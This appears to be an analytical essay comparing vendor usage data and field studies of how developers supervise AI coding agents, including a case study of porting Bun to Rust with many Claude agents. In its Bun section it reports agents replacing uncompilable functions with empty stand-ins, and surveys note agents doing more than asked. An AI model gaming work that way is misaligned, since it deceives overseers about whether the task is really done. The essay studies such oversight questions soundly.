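Anthropic's February study contrasts the length of turns in Claude Code with a capability measure from METR, the organisation that ran the productivity trial. METR tests a model on tasks and estimates its "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a person. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was nearly five hours. In Claude Code, the median turn lasted under a minute, and the 99.9th percentile was about 42 minutes.

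The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that developers use only a small part of what the model can do. The five hours are how long a person would take, and an agent might finish the same task in 20 minutes. METR also tests the model without anyone to interrupt it or answer its questions, and the result has no practical consequences. Jellyfish Research seems to confuse human working time with agent running time when it predicts from METR's trend that agents will be able to run for up to four hours on a single task by the end of 2026.

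The horizon is defined by a 50% success rate, so if the shop's developer handed over ten tasks at that limit, she should expect about five to fail, and she would have to check all ten to find out which. With a longer horizon, she could consider bigger tasks, but she would still have to check the results.

Anthropic says the two measures aren't directly comparable, but still concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, which it calls a "deployment overhang". It also argues that users were probably extending their trust in models they already had, because the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model. As further evidence, it cites its own staff's use of Claude, where the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

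The first argument is good evidence that a model's ability isn't the only limit on how long people let it run, but not that the other limits are unnecessary. Anthropic acknowledges that product improvements could also have lengthened the turns. The second argument is stronger because it includes results, but Claude did the judging, the staff were unusually skilled users, and better models could have caused both changes. Neither argument shows that developers would get better software if they supervised less. Some unused autonomy may well exist, particularly on tasks that are easy to check, but developers who answer for the result may have good reasons not to use all of it.

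### The case for trusting company data over field studies

Vendors can observe rare events that a small study almost certainly misses. Kumar and colleagues recorded 269 prompts. If one turn in a thousand lasts 45 minutes, they would have had only about a 24% chance of seeing one, even with no limit on session length. Huang and colleagues observed people for 45 minutes and Park and colleagues for about 40, so neither could have recorded a turn longer than that. Developers also don't usually start an overnight job while a researcher is watching. The finding that professionals keep agents on short runs could therefore partly reflect session length, although interviews and surveys don't have this problem.

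Companies also have data on newer models than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Kumar and colleagues' participants used in early 2025. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on its staff's most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, though Claude again judged the results. Developers who had good reason to check every line in 2025 may now be doing so out of habit.

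Vendors' usage records are strong evidence about long runs and recent changes, but however many sessions they cover, they can't show whether people read the diff if the tools don't log it. The records also mix professionals with students, hobbyists and people in other occupations, and in Anthropic's February study "experienced" refers to people with many Claude Code sessions rather than many years in the profession. Anthropic's second report leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. People may supervise agents least in that kind of use. The companies also choose which figures to publish, and they benefit if customers believe that others already delegate a great deal.

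### The port of Bun to Rust

The best counterexample to the idea that developers control agents line by line may be the conversion of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner did it in 11 days in May 2026 with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and the change added more than a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,000 hours to read them, or roughly a year of full-time work.

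Jarred Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He discloses that he works there and that he used a model Anthropic hadn't yet released. His employer sells the tools he credits with the result, so it matters how he and others checked the result.

Sumner began by talking with Claude for about three hours, which produced a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. He then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for reasons the change was wrong, and a fourth applied the corrections. When he started the full run, the agents interfered with one another's work within about two minutes, so he told them not to use the Git commands responsible. Later, some agents replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewing agents to reject code that needed a paragraph-long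 comment to justify a workaround, and the problem stopped within hours. He spent most of the 11 days reading outputs and correcting the process instead of fixing the code by hand.

Before merging, Sumner required Bun's entire existing test suite to pass on every platform. The suite contains more than a million checks and is written in TypeScript, so it works the same way whichever language Bun uses. He confirmed that the tests were running, tried out the program and compared much of the Rust code with the original himself. The team later found and fixed 19 regressions. In one, the release build omitted Rust's version of a debugging check, along with a function call inside it that the program needed. The debug build worked, so testing only that build would have missed the fault.

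Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for a million lines of what he calls unreviewed code. He also describes a bitter falling-out with Sumner, whose company used to donate to Zig's foundation. Kelley's objection is still serious, and the 19 regressions show that the tests had gaps. But testing the port was easier than testing in ordinary development, because the tests had to show that the new program behaved like the old one, and a port can pass them while keeping the old bugs. "Unreviewed" is also too strong, since agents reviewed every change and Sumner read part of the code, though no person read all of it.

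Some outside evidence suggests that the port works in practice. Willison (2026) found an unreleased version of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's claim that the tool already uses the Rust version. This shows that Anthropic was willing to rely on the port, but the port could still have serious faults.

The port shows that at least one professional can put a very large, partly unread change into production. It doesn't show that he gave up control, since Sumner decided what to build, tested the process on a small sample, set limits and watched for trouble. Gergely notes in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that such a project needs an engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite and a willingness to spend heavily. The port would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Few ordinary features, and not the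 shop's new phone-number field, start with an existing program that defines the correct behaviour in such detail.

### Where the two kinds of evidence agree and conflict

| Question | Company figures | Field studies | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long is a typical run? | A median turn of about 45 seconds | A few dozen seconds to a minute for production code, according to one interviewee | They agree |
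| Who decides what to build? | Users make about 70% of planning decisions | All 11 developers with a feature to design controlled the design | They broadly agree |
| Do people correct agents? | Experienced users interrupt in around 9% of turns | Developers interrupt, but correct agents more often afterwards | They fit together |
| Do experienced people grant more freedom? | Auto-approval doubles with use of Claude Code | Years of software experience made no clear difference to the autonomy people would accept | They measure different kinds of experience |
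| Do people read the code? | No direct figure | Nine of 13 observed developers read every change | No comparison is possible |

Vendors' figures and field observations conflict most clearly on how much work developers give agents at once and how much of the result they read. The growth in code per engineer at Anthropic and Sumner's port are hard to reconcile with developers reading every change after a step or two. Both examples come from Anthropic, which has early access to powerful models and strong reasons to use them heavily. They may show where the profession is heading, or what is possible only with Anthropic's staff, budget and tests.

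### What a measure of control would need to record

Neither kind of evidence follows the same task from the first instruction to the finished software on a large scale. A measure of control would need to connect at least these things for each task:

1. *The decisions that mattered.* A record could note who decided that the phone number should be optional, and give that more weight than who named a variable.
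2. *What the agent was allowed to do.* This includes the permissions in force and whether a sandbox or backup would have limited the damage. Without it, auto-approval in a disposable test environment looks the same as auto-approval on the live customer table.
3. *What the developer looked at.* Editors could log which parts of a diff appeared on the screen and for how long, and which tests the developer ran before accepting the change.
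4. *What she changed as a result.* This means refusals, interruptions, later objections and manual edits together, so that a developer who switches from one to another doesn't seem to have gained or lost control.
5. *What was at stake and what happened afterwards.* A payment system and a demo need separate figures, and later bug fixes would show whether the checks caught what they should have.

Companies already record much of the second item and parts of the fourth. The third is the most difficult, because a diff can stay on the screen while the developer is away, and a developer who has looked at a change may not have understood it. Researchers could ask a sample of developers to explain a change just after accepting it, then compare their answers with the logs. However, employers might want to use the same logs to judge their staff, and developers who knew this would have a reason to scroll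 slowly through code without reading it so that they appeared to have reviewed it.

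## What interviews and observations can and cannot show

A researcher who sits with a developer can ask about things that logs don't record, such as whether she read the diff or had stepped away. But developers may act differently when they know someone is watching, and those who agree to be observed may differ from those who don't. Most errors like these probably make developers look more careful than they are, but a few make them look less careful, and some could do either.

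### Who agrees to take part

Huang and colleagues recruited 12 of the 13 developers they observed through their own networks and the last through a referral. People in one network often have similar training and habits, so a practice can look universal in the sample when it isn't among developers in general. For the survey, they e-mailed 4,141 people who had contributed to, bookmarked or copied certain GitHub projects, most of them AI tools. Of these, 249 (6%) replied, and the final sample included 99 people, or 2.4% of those invited.

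Developers who had tried agents and given up had little reason to reply, so the average enjoyment rating of 5.11 out of 6 is probably too high for developers in general. It is harder to guess how their absence affects the findings on supervision, because enthusiasts may trust agents more but have also had more time to see them fail.

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed mostly heavy users at companies with generous budgets, and they report that cost mattered little in these users' decisions about oversight. Wu and colleagues surveyed people a year later, and only 9% said that cost and usage limits didn't affect how they used agents. A developer who pays for her own usage may be less willing to have a second agent review the first one's work, so the interviews could make such checks look more common than they are.

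The samples are also overwhelmingly male. Men made up 12 of the 13 developers Huang and colleagues observed (92%), 97 of their 99 survey respondents (98%) and 15 of Dhanorkar and colleagues' 17 interviewees (88%). Huang and colleagues cite an estimate that 91% of developers worldwide are men, so their observed group is about as male as the profession. At that rate, their survey would have included about nine women, but it included one. Nobody knows whether this affects the results, because one or two women per study are too few for a comparison.

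### What a watched session leaves out

Park and colleagues asked participants to bring a non-confidential task with a clear goal they could pursue in about 40 minutes. Huang and colleagues were less strict, but they also had trouble finding experienced developers who could show their work to outsiders.

Tasks that developers can share with researchers are often less sensitive than the rest of their work. Observing these tasks may make developers look less careful than they usually are, since everyone Huang and colleagues observed working on production software read every change. But it may also make them look like better planners, because a participant who chose a task in advance to fit the session has already done some of the planning. Vague requests and bugs that take three days to find rarely suit such a session.

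Each developer also took part in only one session, so the researchers can't separate the effect of the person from that of the task. The three developers who didn't necessarily read the agent's code were all doing unfamiliar work. They may leave code unread whatever they work on, or only when they don't know the field. Watching them on a familiar task too would have helped to distinguish these two explanations. A single session also can't show how someone reviews the tenth diff of a long day, or whether code that looked fine in the session caused trouble a month later.

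Thinking aloud probably makes developers more careful. It is awkward to tell a stranger "I'm accepting this without reading it", and developers have to look at a diff to comment on it. Park and colleagues may have added to this effect by asking participants, shortly before the task, how they usually review or verify an agent's output. But talking also takes attention away from the code, so developers could notice less even if they look at more of it. None of these studies compared the same people's work with and without an observer.

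### What people remember and choose to say

In interviews and surveys, no one watches the developers work, but the results depend on memory. Wu and colleagues asked about the past month or a recent typical month, which is easier to recall than a year, but few people can count how often they approved a command without looking at it closely. The developers in METR's trial misjudged even tasks they had just finished, thinking AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

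People also like to sound responsible. Wu and colleagues reduced this tendency by not asking for names. Dhanorkar and colleagues couldn't do the same in a video interview, and most of their interviewees worked for the same company as the interviewer. That may have led some to present themselves well to a colleague, but it may also have helped others speak openly, since developers elsewhere worried about confidentiality agreements.

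Interviewees are probably under pressure to seem careful, so their admissions of carelessness are usually more believable than their claims of diligence. The interviewer told Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees that the study was about how people oversee agents, but they still said they rarely watched agents work. If anything, they probably watched even less than they said.

### How questions and categories shape the results

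Some questions assume that developers supervise agents. Dhanorkar and colleagues' interview guide includes "How do you govern your agent(s) when they are deployed?" and asks people to describe how they intervene. A developer who usually does neither can say so, but it is easier to think of the one time she did. Park and colleagues asked participants to draw their "supervision workflow", which also makes it hard for a developer to show that she hardly has one.

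Park and colleagues' selection of Reddit threads has a similar effect. They began with 41,757 posts and used a language model to remove those unrelated to AI in software development. The model then marked passages about supervision, and the researchers kept the threads with the most marked passages. This is a sensible way to collect detailed accounts of supervision, but it can't show how common supervision is, because threads by people who rarely check anything would have ranked low.

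Of the 99 survey respondents, 50 mentioned that they directed the requirements and design themselves, though Huang and colleagues hadn't asked whether they wanted to stay in control. This is better evidence than a yes to a direct question, because nobody had suggested the answer. Fifty may also be an undercount, since the other 49 could have done the same without mentioning it.

Researchers' categories shape their findings as much as their questions do. Huang and colleagues report that all 13 observed developers controlled the implementation "at some level". Their examples include reading every line, rejecting a package and fixing the agent's code with a debugger. This category is so broad that almost anyone who stays involved and objects to something would count as being in control. Researchers of vibe coding might classify some of the same behaviour differently. A developer who asks for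 the same banner 30 times could be insisting on a standard or just retrying in the hope of a better result.

Two researchers can also read the same interview differently. In Dhanorkar and colleagues' study, one researcher saw developers' habit of trusting plans and test results as a risky shortcut, while another saw it as a way to cope. They went back to the interviews to look at developers' motives and agreed to describe the habit as an imperfect but necessary shortcut. That description explains why developers do it, but it doesn't make the habit less risky.

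Cut-off points have a smaller effect, with no consistent direction. Huang and colleagues required a ratio of 2.5 to 1 before they called a kind of task suitable or unsuitable. If they had required 2 to 1, brainstorming (11 to 5), work on an interface's appearance (9 to 4) and planning a single feature (6 to 3) would have moved from "controversial" to "maybe suitable", and long sessions (4 to 8) would have become "maybe unsuitable".

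### False and machine-written answers

Surveys that pay people attract false answers, and language models have made these harder to recognise. Wu and colleagues offered six dollars and kept 203 of 583 submissions. Of those they rejected, 43 were duplicates, five contained statements that a bot or language model had written them, and another included an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:". They kept 79 of the 91 submissions from the recruitment site Prolific, but only 124 of the 492 from people who came through social media and referrals.

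Most of the rejections came from a minimum completion time. Completion times in the social media group fell into two clusters, fast and slow, and the researchers excluded everyone in that group who took less than 13 minutes. Under their model, a response of 13.2 minutes was equally likely to belong to either cluster. Near the cutoff, they must therefore have excluded some honest people who read quickly and kept some dishonest people who took longer.

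False answers could distort the results. Random ticks make real links between habits look weaker. A language model that answers as a sensible developer would may make the sample look more careful than it is. Someone who gives every item the same high rating makes unrelated items look linked. But the effect on the main percentages is probably limited. In the survey, 64% of respondents often approve some type of action without close review. If 20 of the 203 remaining responses were false, the share among real respondents would be between 60% and 71%, depending on what the false responses said. The main results also pointed in the same direction in both recruitment groups, which is reassuring because one group needed much more screening than the other.

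### What 13 developers can reveal about the rest

Nine of the 13 developers whom Huang and colleagues observed (69%) read every change. If the researchers had drawn those 13 at random from all experienced developers who use agents, the 95% confidence interval, a range that contains the true share in about 95 of 100 such samples, would run from roughly 42% to 87%. The result would therefore be consistent with anything from fewer than half of these developers reading every change to almost nine in ten doing so. Leaving out the developer who had no agent-written code to review gives nine of 12, with an interval of 47% to 91%.

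A count of zero in a small sample also doesn't show that a behavior is rare. If 21% of professional developers sometimes let an agent work without supervision, a random sample of 13 would still have about a 5% chance (0.79^13) of including none of them. By the usual 5% standard, then, finding none among 13 can't rule out a share of up to about 21% in the profession.

None of the 99 survey respondents described agents as suitable for completely autonomous work. The same calculation would give an upper limit of 3% for the share of developers who hold that view, but this would be misleading because the survey never asked about autonomous work. A developer who sometimes leaves an agent alone overnight could have answered every question without mentioning it.

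These calculations account only for chance variation in random samples, but neither the observed group nor the survey sample was random. The real uncertainty is therefore larger, by an amount nobody can calculate. Suppose half of all developers read every change, and those who do are twice as likely to agree to a session. On average, two-thirds of the volunteers would then read every change, close to the 69% in the study. Observing 1,300 people recruited in the same way would make the estimate more precise but would not remove such a bias.

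### How the findings have aged

Huang and colleagues did their fieldwork between August and October 2025, and participants used models released in 2024 and 2025. The oldest were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. One developer used only models from 2024. A developer who learned to check every line because of GPT-4o's mistakes may have good reason to check less now, or may have kept the habit anyway.

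Several of their findings recur in the two studies from 2026.

| Finding | Huang and colleagues, 2025 | Park and colleagues, 2026 | Wu and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers keep hold of planning | All 11 with a new feature to design controlled the design | Plan is one of the seven stages, and some Reddit users put most of their effort there | Planning was the activity in which the fewest gave agents high autonomy (34%) |
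| They review the result | Nine of 13 read every change | Review had more Reddit excerpts than any other stage | 52% carefully review most or all of the code |
| Agents do more than asked | Eight of 13 said so | Reddit users check for work outside the plan | 51% step in for this reason |
| Working code isn't enough | 67 of 99 named a quality such as correctness or readability | Reddit users complain of repetitive and overly defensive code | 65% have noticed code becoming complex, bloated or hard to maintain |
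| Work with agents is enjoyable | 5.11 out of 6 on average | Not measured | 72% enjoy coding more |

It is encouraging that findings recur across these studies, because the studies differ in method, country and participants' experience. A finding that depended on one research group's contacts or on one model would be less likely to recur. But the studies aren't fully independent. Park and colleagues followed Huang and colleagues in having participants bring their own tasks, and Wu and colleagues drew on Huang and colleagues' paper, among others, to develop their questions. All three studied only people who use agents. If the studies share an error, it would recur along with the findings.

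The figures also don't form a trend. The drop from 69% to 52% in the second row doesn't show that fewer developers now review carefully, because 52% lies well inside the interval for nine of 13, and reading every change while a researcher watches is different from reporting that one carefully reviews most of the code. The studies also sampled different people. Wu and colleagues' respondents had used agents for a median of 12 months, so roughly half had started no earlier than the time of Huang and colleagues' fieldwork. If later adopters are less experienced or less cautious, the average can change even though no individual developer has.

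When a later study asks about a new topic, its findings can likewise look like a change in behaviour. Wu and colleagues found that many people approve risky actions without checking them closely. Huang and colleagues didn't ask a comparable question, so developers may have been just as quick to approve commands in 2025.

Huang and colleagues say that better agents may already have changed which tasks are suitable for them. They expect their core findings to last, namely that the quality of production software matters and requires human supervision and clear communication between people and agents. They also present the study as a record of 2025 that later researchers can use for comparison. Wu and colleagues also expect their results to last, because they asked how developers work, not what a particular agent can do.

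It is hard to tell from these studies which practices will last. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that their interviewees rarely watched agents because the tasks were so short. As agents take on longer tasks, that reason will no longer apply, and the practice may change. Park and colleagues expect that greater autonomy could make some of their seven stages less prominent. Someone will probably still have to decide what production software should do and take responsibility for it, but it is much less certain how much of the code that person will read.

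### What these methods do well

Small studies are much better at discovering that a practice exists than at measuring how common it is. If one developer in ten does something, a random group of 19 has an 86% chance of including at least one who does. A single clear case shows that the practice exists, even if the group isn't random.

Interviews can reveal practices that usage records and questionnaires may miss. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed a developer who gives the same prompt to two agents and trusts the result more when they agree. If the agents come from different companies, each company's records would contain one ordinary session, with no sign of the comparison. Another interviewee used agents to catch up on code changes after paternity leave. A questionnaire about supervision or productivity would probably have had no answer option for either practice.

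Interviews can also reveal different reasons for behaviour that looks the same from outside. One interviewee settles a requirements document, then a technical specification, the interface design and a full implementation plan before any code exists. He wants a list of tasks that the agent can follow without him, because watching and criticising every step "is not scalable if I have to move fast". An observer might take his planning for extreme caution. If his plans turned out to be unreliable, he would presumably change his method, whereas someone who plans to understand the program might carry on.

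Open conversation also lets participants correct the researchers. Park and colleagues' participants, for example, insisted that Wait was a separate stage from Monitor. In a log, both stages would appear as a few minutes without typing.

### A study that would show more

Park and colleagues call for observation over longer periods and for records of how developers interact with agents. A stronger study would combine both with interviews of the same developers.

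A study could start with about 100 developers, drawn at random from everyone at several companies who has access to a coding agent, including people who hardly use it. With a random sample of that size, the margin of error for a percentage is about ten points either way. Some people would refuse to take part, so the companies could supply anonymous usage totals for everyone, which would show whether the volunteers use agents differently from the rest.

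For a year, software would record each participant's prompts, approvals, interruptions and edits, and which diffs they opened. Researchers would also sit with each participant four times and watch whatever they were doing, giving short notice so that participants couldn't choose a neat task in advance. For confidential work, the researcher would need to sign the same agreements as the staff.

The interviews would start from the records. A researcher might remind the shop's developer that she accepted a change to the phone-number field after 40 seconds last Tuesday, and ask what she had looked at. The developer would have a specific event to recall and could add details missing from the log, such as that she had already tried out the form.

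Combining the methods would also let researchers measure some of the errors instead of guessing at them:

- Comparing observed days with ordinary ones would show how much more carefully people work in front of a researcher.
- Asking developers how often they read diffs, then checking the records, would show how far memory can be trusted.
- Following the same people through several model releases would show whether individuals change their habits or new users bring different ones.
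- Having a second team sort the material without knowing the first team's categories would show how much "control" depends on who is looking for it.

At an hour and a quarter per visit, the study's sessions alone would take 500 hours, compared with about 16 for Huang and colleagues' observations. Some participants would leave, and permanent recording could also change how developers behave, although they may well stop thinking about it after a few weeks. Employers would have to agree never to see individual records. The study would describe what developers do, but it wouldn't show whether close supervision improves the software. Testing that would still require randomly assigning some developers to supervise closely.

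Huang and colleagues instead propose, as a next step, studying developers whom their peers respect, or who have highly automated setups and a record of shipping working software. This would be a good way to find practices worth copying, but it would show even less about what most developers do.
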